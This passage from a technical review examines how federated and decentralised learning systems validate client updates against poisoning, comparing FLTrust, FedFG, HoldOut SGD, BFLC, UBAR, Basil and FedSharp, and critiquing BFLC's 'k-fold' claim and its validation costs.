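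Pooling the clients' data avoids the need for an outside supplier but gives up some of the privacy that federated learning exists to protect. Abed and colleagues argue that a hospital federation cannot assume a common set at all, because the records that would form it cannot leave the hospitals. Noise helps only at a price. Differential privacy has a parameter $\varepsilon$, and smaller values mean more privacy. If a client randomises a label among ten classes before sending it, the true label survives with probability at most

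$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+9}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, a label stays unchanged only 23% of the time. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, a 10-point fall in a model's real accuracy would show up as a fall of about 1.5 points, and the auditors would need nearly 50 times as many examples to detect it as clearly. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the label stays unchanged 94% of the time, but the protection is weak. This noise protects only the label, and the image or medical record needs noise too.

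Attackers can also read a public set. Suppose a model has 100,000 parameters and the validation set has 1,000 examples. Any small update orthogonal to the loss gradients of all 1,000 examples leaves those losses unchanged, to first order. That leaves at least 99,000 independent directions in which an attacker can move the model without affecting its score. To find these directions, the attacker needs the examples, which a public set provides.

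The vehicle design therefore hides the test set from the clients that train, in case they train to fit it. But this means only the validators can recompute a score, and one corrupt validator could leak the examples. In T-BFL every node holds the set, so it isn't hidden from any of them. Cryptographic methods could let a validator prove that a score is correct without revealing the examples, but they add computation.

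The set also goes out of date. New slang appears on phones, or a hospital buys a different scanner, and an update that helps with current data may look useless or harmful on old examples. BDFL deals with this by collecting new examples periodically, but each collection gives attackers another chance to contribute. Suppose the new examples are harder and lower every honest model's accuracy from 80% to 76%. If the threshold still uses the mean and standard deviation of recent scores on the old set, the contract will reject all the honest models. Auditors can prevent this by first rescoring the earlier models on the new set.

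Finally, validators who use the same test set share its errors. If a model is 80% accurate, its measured accuracy on 100 examples has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and having ten validators repeat the test on the same examples doesn't reduce it. If each validator had a separate sample of 100, averaging their results would reduce it to 1.3 points. If the shared set contains no examples of a rare disease, every validator will miss an update that makes the model worse on that disease. Requiring a two-thirds majority protects against validators who lie, but not against these shared errors.

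### When the examples do not match the data

Experiments on root datasets give some idea of how good a match the set needs to be. Besides representative sets, Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with sets of 100 examples that over-represented one class. The table gives the percentage error rate for different shares of that class under the attack they designed against FLTrust, with 20% of clients malicious.

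| Task | Attack | Representative set | 40% one class | 60% one class | 80% one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, non-IID | None | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| | Adaptive | 6 | 8 | 13 | 90 |
| Clothing images | None | 11 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| | Adaptive | 14 | 16 | 90 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 18 | 18 | 21 | 90 |
| | Adaptive | 20 | 27 | 68 | 90 |
| Tissue images | None | 10 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
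| | Adaptive | 13 | 14 | 89 | 89 |
| Phone motion sensors | None | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| | Adaptive | 5 | 6 | 9 | 48 |

Moderate skew does little harm, but beyond that the protection tends to fail well before accuracy without an attack suffers. With 60% of the clothing images from one class, the model's error rate without an attack is 15%, only four points worse than with a representative set, but under attack it is 90%, the same as guessing. Monitoring only accuracy in normal use would therefore give almost no warning. The protection probably fails because the server's own update mostly improves recognition of one class, while honest updates improve recognition of all of them. Honest updates therefore agree less with the server's and get smaller trust scores, which leaves the attackers with a larger share of the total weight.

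Mouri and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes. As the share of one class in the root dataset rose from 0.1 to 0.7, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.91% to 61.9%. Their own attack, with 20% of clients malicious, lowered accuracy by a further 8.83 points at a share of 0.1 and 14.82 points at 0.7, to about 65% and 47%. They conclude that FLTrust is highly sensitive to the class distribution of its root dataset.

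The decline on Purchase is steadier than in Cao and colleagues' tests, without a sudden collapse. One reason may be that the attack uses no knowledge of the defence. The starting point also differs, because a balanced set would give each of the 100 classes a share of 0.01, and even the best setting gave one class ten times that. At 0.7, the other 99 classes shared only 30 examples, so at least 69 classes had none. The model still reached 61.9%, so clients' updates can improve a model on classes missing from the root dataset as long as nobody attacks.

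Both experiments used FLTrust's direction score, but a skewed set would also distort an accuracy test like BDFL's. If 60% of the examples belong to one class, a useless model that always predicts that class scores 60% and beats an honestly trained model that is right 55% of the time. Both experiments varied only the class proportions, so they did not measure the effect of other mismatches. For example, Google's employees presumably type differently from the average Gboard user in ways that class proportions would not show.

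### Synthetic examples

Generating the validation set artificially would avoid both labelling and pooling data. *FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026) splits each client's model into an extractor, which turns an image into a list of features and never leaves the client, and a classifier, which turns the features into an answer. Each client also trains a generator, a network that turns random noise into artificial features resembling those the extractor produces for a given class. The client sends its classifier and generator to a server.

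The server averages all the generators, uses the result to produce labelled artificial features, and tests every client's classifier on them. It rejects any client whose predictions differ from the other clients' by more than a threshold calculated from the median difference, or whose share of the total accuracy is too low. With ten clients, an equal share would be 10%, and the cut-off is 5%. The server then averages the remaining classifiers and generators, with weights proportional to their accuracy.

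The experiments had ten clients, with attacks starting at round 20. On IID digits with 20% of clients malicious, FedFG reached 94.9% accuracy when attackers reversed their updates and 95.6% when they scaled them up to pull the model towards a bad one. GAN-Filter, an earlier method that uses the shared model to guide the generator, reached 94.4% under reversed updates and 9.6% under scaled-up ones. Attackers who corrupt the shared model also corrupt the examples GAN-Filter uses to judge their updates.

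FedFG's examples come from the clients, so the server now trusts the clients. It averages their generators before it has rejected anyone, and the proof by Blanchard and colleagues that one client can move a weighted average anywhere applies to generators as well. Three malicious clients out of ten could in principle push the average to a generator that produces the features of a 3 when the server requests a 5, and send classifiers trained to match. If their classifiers scored 100% on the artificial features and the honest ones scored 10%, each honest client's share of the total accuracy would be 2.7%, and the server would reject all seven.

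None of the three attacks in the experiments targeted the generator in this way. The comparison of predictions is harder to corrupt because honest classifiers should still agree on strange inputs. It relies on the median, which offers no guarantee once half the clients are malicious, although accuracy on clothing images hardly fell even then. Wang and colleagues prove that training converges, but the proof assumes that the server correctly identifies the honest clients in nearly every round, so it can't show that the synthetic examples make this possible.

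### A trusted set used only at the start

A group could instead agree on a small clean set and use it only to train or check the first model. This would limit the labelling work, and attackers would gain nothing by fitting later updates to examples that are no longer used for scoring. The group would still have to trust whoever supplied the set, and a bad choice could affect the whole run.

BDFL's auditors use an initial set and model to vet the data that clients contribute. This check can reject useful data and accept data that skews the set. If the initial model has never seen a rare disease, it will do badly on an honest hospital's examples of it, and the auditors will throw out the data they most need. But correctly labelled examples of a single easy class will pass. If the initial set has 1,000 balanced images in ten classes and malicious clients add 1,250 genuine images of one digit,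 that digit makes up 60% of the new set. The auditors could prevent this by checking the class balance, but they would need to know the right balance.

A clean start also helps only for a while. In some experiments, Wang and colleagues began the attack at round 0 instead of round 20. Several defences collapsed, especially on non-IID data, and GAN-Filter did badly because it never had a clean model to learn from. FedFG failed in one case, with non-IID digits and 30% of clients sending reversed updates. The 20 honest rounds therefore made some defences look stronger than they are. Even with those rounds, GAN-Filter collapsed under the scaled-up attack that followed.

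Without trusted data, participants can check updates only against one another or against data that some of them supplied. Abed and colleagues tested the first option in a system where small committees, with no validation set, compare each update's size and direction with those of updates they already hold. When 8 of 20 nodes sent reversed updates, the model reached 77.6% accuracy on medical images. When 10 did, it reached only 13.2%, because there were enough reversed updates to make honest ones look abnormal, and the committees rejected 96% of the honest updates. Abed and colleagues conclude that tolerating more than half malicious nodes would require an outside reference such as FLTrust's root dataset, which would bring back the trusted component that decentralisation is meant to remove.

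## Validators who test updates on their own data

Every client already has labelled examples for training. Clients that don't train in a given round can use their own data to test the others' updates. The group then needs no public test set or pooled records, and attackers can't read the test examples and design updates around them.

Two honest validators who test the same update on their own data will score it differently, and nobody else can rerun either test. The group therefore needs a rule that turns conflicting scores into one decision, even when some scores are false. Of two protocols from 2020 that have such a rule, HoldOut SGD counts votes and BFLC takes the median score. Peer-to-peer methods such as UBAR need no common decision because each participant tests what its neighbours send and keeps whatever helps its own model.

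### HoldOut SGD

Azulay, Globerson and colleagues (2020), in *HoldOut SGD*, describe a method that picks two groups of clients at random in every round. The $N_p$ proposers train and send updates, and the $N_c$ voters are the validators. The method assumes that a fraction $f$ of all clients is Byzantine. In the version with a server, a round has four steps:

1. Each proposer computes an update on a small batch of its own data and sends it to the server.
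2. The server forwards all the proposals to every voter.
3. Each voter draws $m_c$ examples from its own data, applies each proposal to a copy of the shared model and measures the loss. It votes for the $(1-f)N_p$ proposals with the lowest loss.
4. The server accepts every proposal with at least $(1-f)N_c$ votes and averages the accepted ones.

With 30 proposers, 30 voters and $f = 1/3$, each voter supports 20 proposals, and a proposal needs 20 votes. If all 10 dishonest voters support a corrupt proposal, it still needs votes from 10 of the 20 honest voters.

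The server can always accept at least one proposal if every voter casts a full ballot. The 30 voters cast 20 votes each, or 600 in total, so the 30 proposals receive 20 votes on average and at least one must have 20 or more. The same argument works for any numbers, because the average is always $(1-f)N_c$ votes per proposal. If the ten dishonest voters sent nothing, the average would fall to 13.3, and the server might have no proposal to accept.

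Even a non-empty set may not be honest. Dishonest voters can each give their 20 votes to the ten corrupt proposals and ten of the honest ones. Each of the other ten honest proposals then needs votes from all 20 honest voters, so a single honest voter whose examples happen to disfavour it can block it. The fixed ballot also causes a problem when the random draw produces more corrupt proposers than expected. If 12 of the 30 are corrupt, only 18 proposals are honest, so an honest voter must give two of their 20 votes to corrupt proposals, however bad those are.

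Azulay and colleagues prove that the method converges under some standard simplifying assumptions. All clients' data come from the same distribution, the gradient on any example has length at most $G$, and the loss is bowl-shaped, with a curvature between $h$ and $H$. Fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, and both groups are large enough to have an honest majority in every round with high probability. If $L$ is the loss over everyone's data, $w^*$ the best model and $w_T$ the model after $T$ rounds, then

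$$\mathbb{E}[L(w_T)] - L(w^*) = O\!\left(\frac{G^2}{h\sqrt{m_c}} + \frac{H G^2}{h^2}\,\frac{\log T}{T}\right)$$

The second term goes to zero as training continues, but the first depends only on how many examples each voter uses, and quadrupling that number halves it.

This term comes from the voters' sampling error. For small steps, ranking proposals by loss is almost the same as ranking them by how well they agree with the voter's own gradient, for the same reason that Zeno and FLTrust nearly agree. A corrupt proposal can win an honest voter's support only by displacing an honest proposal, so it must agree with that gradient at least about as well as the proposal it displaced. But the voter estimates the gradient from $m_c$ examples, so the estimate differs from the true gradient by up to about $G/\sqrt{m_c}$, and this error recurs in every round.

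Adding voters does not shrink the first term, because the proof relies on one honest voter for each accepted proposal and does not use the others' agreement. In practice, a large committee should do better than the bound, since its members' sampling errors are independent.

The proof also has two gaps. First, it assumes only that most proposers are honest. That condition holds when 12 of 30 proposers are corrupt, yet in that case the corrupt proposals win votes without displacing any honest ones. Second, it treats the displaced honest proposal as independent of the voter's sample, but the proposal ranked low because of that sample.

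Azulay and colleagues simulated 100 nodes, of which about 33% were Byzantine. Each node held 2,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, or 1,000 from CIFAR-10. The MNIST experiments used 30 proposers and 30 voters, and the CIFAR-10 experiments used 12 of each. The Byzantine proposers made small shifts to their updates, as in *A Little Is Enough*. Unlike in the original attack, they knew the honest updates and could run the aggregation rule themselves to find the largest shift it would accept. The Byzantine voters supported every corrupt proposal and spread their remaining votes at random.

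On MNIST, HoldOut SGD was the only method that the attack did not damage. The trimmed mean lost 4% in test accuracy and Krum more than 50%. On CIFAR-10, HoldOut SGD lost about 15%, the trimmed mean 50% and Krum more than 65%. With no attackers, HoldOut SGD learned MNIST as fast as plain averaging. These results favour testing updates over comparing them with each other. However, the experiments included no other method that tests updates, such as Zeno, did not cover backdoors, and used nodes that all drew their data from the same distribution.

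The fixed number of votes per voter may account for some of the loss on CIFAR-10. With 12 proposers, each voter casts about eight votes. If 33 of the 100 nodes are Byzantine, a random draw of 12 proposers includes at least five Byzantine nodes 35% of the time, which leaves at most seven honest proposals for about eight votes.

The attack also exploits a weakness of any loss ranking. The mean of several honest updates is usually better than any one of them, because their random errors cancel. Suppose 20 honest updates scatter around the best update with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each parameter, and the loss grows with the squared distance from that best update. An attacker can take the mean of the 20, shift every parameter by $0.97\sigma$, and match the expected loss of a typical honest update. With a smaller shift, the attacker's update would rank ahead of most honest ones.

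All these results come from the version with an honest server, which picks the two groups, collects the votes and computes the average. Azulay and colleagues also specify a version without a server, in which proposers and voters broadcast their messages to all $n$ participants, and everyone counts the votes and computes the new model. A dishonest voter could send different ballots to different participants, who would then compute different models, each valid under the rules. To prevent this, another random committee agrees on one model using the agreement procedure of Algorand, a blockchain. A cryptographic lottery, also from Algorand, chooses the groups so that nobody can predict or influence the choice. This version requires fewer than a third of participants to be Byzantine, instead of fewer than half. With 1,000 participants and groups of 30, it also increases the number of messages per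 round from 60 to 60,000, not counting the agreement step. Azulay and colleagues left testing this version to future work.

### BFLC

Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus*, replace the server with a blockchain that only authorised devices can use. Their system, BFLC, begins with a random model in the first block. Each round then works as follows:

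1. Clients outside the committee download the latest model from the chain, train it on their own data and send their updates to the committee.
2. Each committee member applies every update to a copy of the model and measures its accuracy on its own data. The median of the members' results becomes the update's score.
3. The committee writes each qualifying update to the chain in its own block, together with its score and its sender's address.
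4. Once the chain holds $k$ updates for the round, a smart contract triggers aggregation, and the combined model goes into the next block.
5. The clients whose updates qualified provide the next committee, and the old members cannot serve twice in a row.

If $k$ is 10, the models are in blocks 0, 11, 22 and so on, with the accepted updates between them. Anyone on the chain can therefore recompute the aggregation, but not the scores, because committee members never share the data they used to compute them. Li and colleagues don't specify the score an update needs to qualify.

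The median protects the score as long as most of the committee is honest. Suppose three honest members measure a harmful update at 30%, 32% and 35%, and two accomplices report 95% and 98%. The median is 35%, no higher than the highest honest result. If the accomplices instead report 10% for a good update that the honest members measure at 80%, 82% and 84%, the median is 80%. Three accomplices among the five members would be enough to control the score.

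The main test used FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes, grouped by writer. Li and colleagues simulated 900 devices with unequal amounts of non-IID data. In each round a fixed share of the devices was active, and 40% of the active devices served on the committee. The table gives the final models' accuracy in per cent.

| Share of devices active | BFLC | Ordinary federated learning |
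|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.33 | 90.02 |
| 20% | 89.89 | 90.20 |
| 30% | 90.02 | 90.29 |
| 40% | 89.87 | 90.11 |
| 50% | 89.78 | 90.42 |

A model trained on all the data in one place reached 91.34% accuracy. With no attackers, the committee lowers accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Li and colleagues write that BFLC gets closer to ordinary federated learning as more devices take part, but the gap is almost as wide at 50% participation as at 10%.

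One reason for the gap could be that fewer clients train. At 10% activity, 90 devices train in ordinary federated learning, but only 54 train in BFLC because the other 36 are validating. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because at 20% activity BFLC has 108 devices training and its 89.89% is still slightly below the 90.02% that ordinary federated learning gets with 90. But the differences are small enough to be chance.

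Li and colleagues then made some devices malicious. These devices added random noise to their updates and, when on the committee, colluded by scoring one another's updates between 90% and 100%. With 10% of devices active and a fifth of those on the committee, BFLC withstood a much higher proportion of malicious devices than either plain averaging or the coordinate-wise median did. Random noise is easy to detect, though, because it lowers accuracy on almost anyone's data. The colluders only inflated scores, and Li and colleagues did not describe any test of bad-mouthing, in which a validator falsely rejects an honest update.

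*Enhancing Split Learning with Sharded and Blockchain-Enabled SplitFed Approaches* (Sokhankhosh, Hassan and Rouhani, 2025) applies the committee and the median to split learning, in which clients train the first layers of a model and a server trains the rest. Several servers, each with its own group of clients, test one another's models on local data, and a smart contract keeps the models with the best median scores. In a test on non-IID clothing images, 47% of 36 nodes were malicious. They poisoned their training data and, when on the committee, voted for the worst models. The final test loss was 0.325, about the same as the 0.339 without an attack. Without a committee, the attack raised the same system's loss from 0.296 to 1.010. The paper's analysis requires the number of models kept to be less than half the size of the committee, but the test kept three out of six, so the analysis doesn't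 guarantee this result.

Some later designs have validators test the combined model instead of each client's update. In *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (2023), voters test it on their private test sets and take a majority vote. To decide how to vote, they can, for instance, compare its score with the previous round's. Each voter has only one model to test, but a bad result doesn't show which client caused it.

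*A Decentralized Federated Learning Framework via Committee Mechanism with Convergence Guarantee* (Che, Li and colleagues, 2021), from the same university as BFLC, drops the accuracy test. Committee members train on their own data and compare the resulting updates with the clients', much as the server does in FLTrust. When attacks are likely, the committee accepts the updates most similar to its own, but when everyone is honest, it accepts the least similar ones because they speed up learning on non-IID data. A group that doesn't know whether it is under attack can't tell which rule to use.

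### Testing the neighbours' models

In a peer-to-peer network, as in BDFL, each node keeps its own model and combines it with those its neighbours send. Plain averaging is more dangerous here than with a server, because damage spreads through the network. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* that one attacker can move the model of a node it isn't directly connected to by any amount it likes. Suppose the target is two links away, and both it and the node in between have four neighbours. Each averages five models, which shrinks the attacker's change to a fifth each time, so the attacker sends 25 times the change it wants.

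Their defence, UBAR, has each node judge its neighbours in two stages. The node first keeps a fixed share of its neighbours, those whose models are closest to its own. It then measures the loss of each of these models on a batch of its own training data, keeps the ones that do at least as well as its own model, and averages them into $R_i$. If none does as well, $R_i$ is the best of those that passed the first stage. Finally the node mixes this with its own model $x_i$ and takes a training step of size $\lambda$ along the gradient of its own loss $\ell_i$. In the experiments the mix was half and half:

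$$x_i \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}x_i + \tfrac{1}{2}R_i - \lambda\nabla \ell_i(x_i)$$

For example, suppose a node's own loss is 0.50 and it keeps the nearest three of its five neighbours:

| Neighbour | Distance from own model | Loss on own data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.45 | Kept |
| B | 2 | 0.55 | Rejected on loss |
| C | 3 | 0.48 | Kept |
| D | 9 | 0.40 | Rejected on distance |
| E | 40 | 3.00 | Rejected on distance |

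The node averages the models of A and C. The distance stage saves it from testing E, which is clearly malicious, but also discards D, the best model of the five. Guo and colleagues included this stage to save computation, and rely on the loss test to catch malicious models close enough to pass it.

The nodes do not vote, so the method needs no honest majority, and a dishonest node's false verdict does not affect any other node. The method does require that the honest nodes remain connected to one another and that each node has some idea of how many of its neighbours are honest. Guo and colleagues suggest that a node with no idea assume only one is. By contrast, *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025) describes a scheme that filters neighbours only by how far their models are from the node's own, and it assumes that more than half of every node's neighbours are honest.

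Guo and colleagues tested UBAR on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 30 honest nodes and enough Byzantine ones to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the network. The Byzantine nodes sent random models, reversed the signs of their parameters, or used a hidden attack, which stays close to the honest models but still does harm. They measured the accuracy of the worst honest node, a stricter standard than the average. UBAR converged in every case. Under the hidden attack at 50%, the median, Krum and the two other distance-based rules they tried all failed. All the nodes had IID data, and Guo and colleagues left the non-IID case to future work.

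UBAR also uses training data as its validation set. A node's own model has usually been trained on the images in the test batch, while its neighbours' models may not have been, so its own model has an advantage in the comparison. With small local datasets, a node could reject honest neighbours for this reason alone.

*Basil* (Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr, 2021) arranges the nodes in a ring, where they train in turn. Each node stores the latest models from several nodes before it, picks the one with the lowest loss on a batch of its own data, trains it further and sends it on. If at most $b$ nodes are Byzantine, storing $b+1$ models guarantees that at least one is honest. With 33 attackers among 100 nodes, that guarantee requires 34 stored models, but Elkordy and colleagues calculate that if the ring order is random, the chance that ten are not enough is about 0.05%. On CIFAR-10 with IID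 data and attackers sending random models, Basil's accuracy was about 16 points higher than UBAR's. Part of the advantage comes from the ring, since a model that passes through many nodes in turn accumulates all their training, while in UBAR a node's work reaches only its neighbours in each round.

UBAR and Basil both failed when Elkordy and colleagues gave each node images of a single class. A high loss on a node's own data could then mean that a model was corrupt or merely that it had learned other classes. When no neighbour's model does as well as a node's own, a UBAR node mixes in only the best of those that passed the first stage, so models don't spread fully through the network. Even with no attackers, UBAR learned nothing useful, while Basil performed poorly but still passed models around the ring.

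Elkordy and colleagues made Basil work again by having each node anonymously share 5% of its data with all the others before training. At 500 images per node, that is 25 images each and 2,500 in total. Nodes must be willing to reveal those images, so this method suits holiday photographs of landmarks, their example, better than medical records. It also brings back a common pool of data, which malicious nodes can poison.

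*FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports another weakness in Basil, found by simulating radio links that add a little random noise to every model sent. The noise builds up as models pass from node to node. An attacker can send the mean of the honest models with one parameter changed by a large amount. This model carries less noise than any honest model, so it often has the lowest loss and Basil selects it. The mean gives attackers the same advantage against HoldOut SGD.

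In FedSharp each node stores models from $2b$ predecessors. It discards any model whose deviation from the coordinate-wise median is concentrated in a few parameters, then averages the $b$ models with the lowest loss instead of relying on one. Averaging also cancels much of the noise. Sinha and colleagues tested FedSharp with 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine, on IID and moderately non-IID data. The figures are accuracy ranges in per cent across the attacks and data splits.

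| | Basil | FedSharp |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 29.4–38.1 | 93.5–94.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0–30.5 | 32.8–48.8 |

Most of the gap is due to noise, since Basil deteriorated in much the same way without Byzantine nodes. When Sinha and colleagues added Basil's data sharing, Basil came close to FedSharp in one case, non-IID CIFAR-10 images with attackers sending the altered mean. Basil reached 31.6% and FedSharp 33.0%, a difference they say is too small to establish from a single run.

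The first filter also suits the attack they tested. It divides the largest deviation in any parameter by the typical deviation, and rejects a model if the ratio is above about 12. In a model with 100,000 parameters, changing a single one gives a ratio of up to 316. Shifting every parameter by the same small amount, as in *A Little Is Enough*, gives a ratio of 1 and passes the filter, so only the loss ranking can catch it.

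Some schemes assume that the nodes' data differ. In *Bristle* (2021), nodes start from the same pre-trained network and exchange only its last layer. Each node uses distance to decide which neighbours' layers to examine first, then tests them class by class on its own data so that it can update its output layer selectively. In *SAGE* (2026), each client keeps its own classifier instead of sharing a common model, and looks for the one neighbour whose features best suit its data. The client sends a few held-out inputs to the candidates, receives their predictions and computes the loss itself, because only it has the labels. It doesn't have to download every candidate's model, but the candidates see the inputs.

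### What the nodes lose without a common model

For a phone keyboard or a hospital with unusual patients, a model fitted to local data may be better than a shared one. But if the group wants a single model to publish or license, a peer-to-peer scheme leaves it with one model per node, and somebody has to choose among them. The average accuracy may hide some bad models, which is why Guo and colleagues report the worst accuracy.

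The nodes also lose the ability to act together against an attacker. A committee that rejects an update protects every node, and the group can lower the sender's reputation or expel it. In UBAR, a node that rejects a neighbour protects only itself, so each of the attacker's other neighbours must detect the attacker independently. The attacker can also send each neighbour a different model, tailored to what that neighbour will accept. BDFL avoids some of these problems by having a common set of auditors judge the nodes' separate models.

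*Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (2023) concludes that peer-to-peer learning is always less robust than learning with a server, however the participants are connected and whether or not they use robust aggregation. One of its attacks isolates a single victim so that it and the other honest participants cannot learn from each other. Self-testing makes it harder to feed the victim a bad model but does not restore its access to good ones. The paper finds that the gap in robustness can be narrowed only by restricting who connects to whom and giving up efficiency. UBAR's success with 50% attackers does not contradict this, because Guo and colleagues kept the honest nodes connected in their networks. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) points out that earlier studies of changing networks do not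 consider attackers who hide honest neighbours, invent links or send false reports about who is connected.

Relying on local judgement can also weaken privacy. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (2022) argues that robust rules work by giving a node's own state more weight than what its neighbours send. The model the node sends out then reflects its own data more strongly, which makes those data easier to reconstruct. The paper demonstrates this on a rule that limits how far neighbours can pull a node's model, not on UBAR. UBAR may carry a similar risk because it also favours a node's own state. It admits only the models closest to the node's own and, on non-IID data, may mix in just one of them.

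## What validation costs, and what k-fold means here

Participants use computing time and bandwidth when they test updates on their own data. In BFLC, every committee member downloads and tests every update in the round. Li and colleagues correctly claim that a committee needs far fewer tests than a group in which everyone checks everyone else, but they are wrong that changing the committee each round achieves k-fold cross-validation.

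### Ordinary k-fold cross-validation

K-fold cross-validation estimates how well a training method will do on new data when examples are too scarce to set many aside for testing. With 1,000 examples and $k=5$, the analyst splits the data into five folds of 200, trains a model on four of them and tests it on the fifth. The analyst does this five times, so that each fold serves once as the test set. With $n$ examples in total, the estimate is the average error

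$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f^{(-i)}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f^{(-i)}$ is the model trained without the fold that contains example $i$, and $\ell$ measures the error of its answer. Each example counts exactly once, and the model that answers it has never trained on it. The price is $k$ times as many training runs, as the *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) points out.

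A k-fold estimate describes the training method more than any particular model. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove for ordinary linear regression that the estimate is closer to the average error of models trained on other samples from the same population than to the error of the model being tested. They also show that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow, because the folds share training data and their errors are correlated. In one simulation, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

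*Federated brain tumor segmentation* (Manthe, Duffner and Lartizien, 2024) used five-fold cross-validation to compare training methods on scans from 23 institutions. Each institution split its own patients into five folds, and each test fold combined one fold from every institution. Each method therefore needed five complete federated runs, each representing about 20 hours of training, for a total of about 100 hours. The study used cross-validation to compare finished methods, not to accept or reject updates during training.

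### What BFLC's rotating committee does

Li and colleagues reason that committee members don't train in the round they serve, so their data form a validation set that changes whenever the members do. They repeat the claim in the journal version of the paper. Other work uses the term just as loosely, such as *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (2019), which describes clients testing one another's updates as client-side cross-validation.

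In BFLC, each update gets one score from one committee, and nobody trains another version of the model without that committee's data. The shared model has already learned from those data, because committee members come from the clients whose updates qualified in the previous round and went into the model. It is therefore likely to be more accurate on their examples than on new ones. This matters less for comparing updates, since they all start from the same model.

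Rotation doesn't guarantee equal coverage either. Suppose 90 nodes draw a committee of 18 at random each round. Over five rounds, each node has a $0.8^5$, or 33%, chance of never serving, whereas five fixed folds would use every node's data exactly once. Electing the clients with the best scores makes coverage even less equal, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A phone whose owner has unusual handwriting will tend to send updates that do badly on other people's data. It will then rarely join the committee, so its data will rarely be used to judge other updates. Li and colleagues consider random election better for the model but weaker against attackers who pose as normal clients.

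The rotating committee can still be a sound design. Validators want to know whether a particular update improves the current model, which even a perfect k-fold estimate would mostly not measure. Rotation also limits the influence of any one group's data. "Rotating hold-out validation" would be a more accurate name than "k-fold".

### Counting the tests

Each of the $Q$ committee members tests the update from each of the $P$ trainers, so a round takes $P \times Q$ tests. If all $P+Q$ nodes trained and each tested every update, a round would take $(P+Q)^2$ tests. Li and colleagues' attack experiment had 90 active devices, with 72 training and 18 on the committee, which gives 1,296 tests per round instead of 8,100.

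A scheme closer to k-fold would split $N$ nodes into $k$ fixed groups and test every update on the data of every group except its sender's. Each of the $N$ updates then needs $N(k-1)/k$ tests, for a total of

$$N^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}$$

With 90 nodes in five groups, that is 6,480 tests.

| Scheme with 90 nodes | Updates per round | Tests per update | Tests per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of 18 | 72 | 18 | 1,296 |
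| Committee of 36 | 54 | 36 | 1,944 |
| Five groups, each update tested outside its own group | 90 | 72 | 6,480 |
| Everyone tests everyone | 90 | 90 | 8,100 |

The five-group scheme gives every node's data equal influence, but it takes five times as many tests as the committee of 18 and yields only 25% more updates. It isn't k-fold cross-validation, because all five groups help to train the one shared model. To keep each group's data out of a model, the nodes would have to train five models in parallel, each leaving out a different group. This would take the same 6,480 tests per round, since each model has 72 trainers and 18 testers, but each node would have to train four models instead of one.

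The committee's advantage shrinks if it grows with the group. In BFLC's largest normal run, 450 devices were active and 40% of them served on the committee, so 180 members each tested 270 updates, or 48,600 tests in all. Adding members doesn't divide the work, because each member still tests every update, and it leaves fewer clients to train.

### The load on one committee member

The figures in this paragraph and the next are illustrative. Suppose the model takes up 100 MB, which is about 25 million parameters at four bytes each. Each of the 18 committee members downloads 72 updates, or 7.2 GB, per round. This takes six minutes at 20 MB per second, the speed Manthe and colleagues assumed from the best-connected institution in a brain-tumour challenge. A trainer that sends its update directly to all 18 members uploads 1.8 GB, compared with 100 MB if it could use a server. The committee receives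 about 130 GB per round in total.

Suppose the member tests each update on 1,000 examples, for a total of 72,000 per round. Training on an example takes roughly three times as much computation as testing on it, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to find the gradient. If the member instead trained on the same 1,000 examples for five passes, that would take about as much computation as testing 15,000 examples, so validation takes almost five times as much as training. If clients make only one pass through their data per round, validation takes about 24 times as much.

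Manthe and colleagues' measurements suggest that the ratio can be higher for medical images. On their hardware, a training step on four patients took 1.86 seconds, and testing a model on one patient took 0.80 seconds. A hospital with 40 patients would finish one pass of training in 19 seconds, but testing updates from 18 other hospitals on all 40 patients would take almost ten minutes. Testing on eight patients would cut this to about two minutes, but the results would be weak evidence of a small improvement.

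BFLC also stores every accepted update on the blockchain. If the group accepts 50 updates of 100 MB in a round, the chain grows by 5.1 GB that round, including the new shared model. Li and colleagues suggest that nodes with little space delete old blocks, or that a trusted third party store the files while the chain keeps only their addresses. The second option would bring back a central party, though one that doesn't judge updates. In the journal version, they acknowledge that decentralised training uses more bandwidth than training with a server, and report that BFLC uses less than other decentralised methods.

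### Validators who train before they judge

Some designs also require validators to train. *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (Chen, Asif and colleagues, 2021) proposes VBFL, in which devices take turns as trainers, validators and miners, and the miners record the validators' votes on a blockchain. In the first test they tried, each validator measured the accuracy of the previous shared model and of the trainer's new model, and voted against the trainer if accuracy had dropped too far.

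The test failed when Chen and colleagues simulated 20 devices that shared MNIST's handwritten digits at random, three of which added heavy noise to their models. The honest models also lost a lot of accuracy compared with the shared model, so no threshold separated them from the malicious ones. They probably lost accuracy because five more passes through one client's images undid some of the benefit the shared model gets from averaging.

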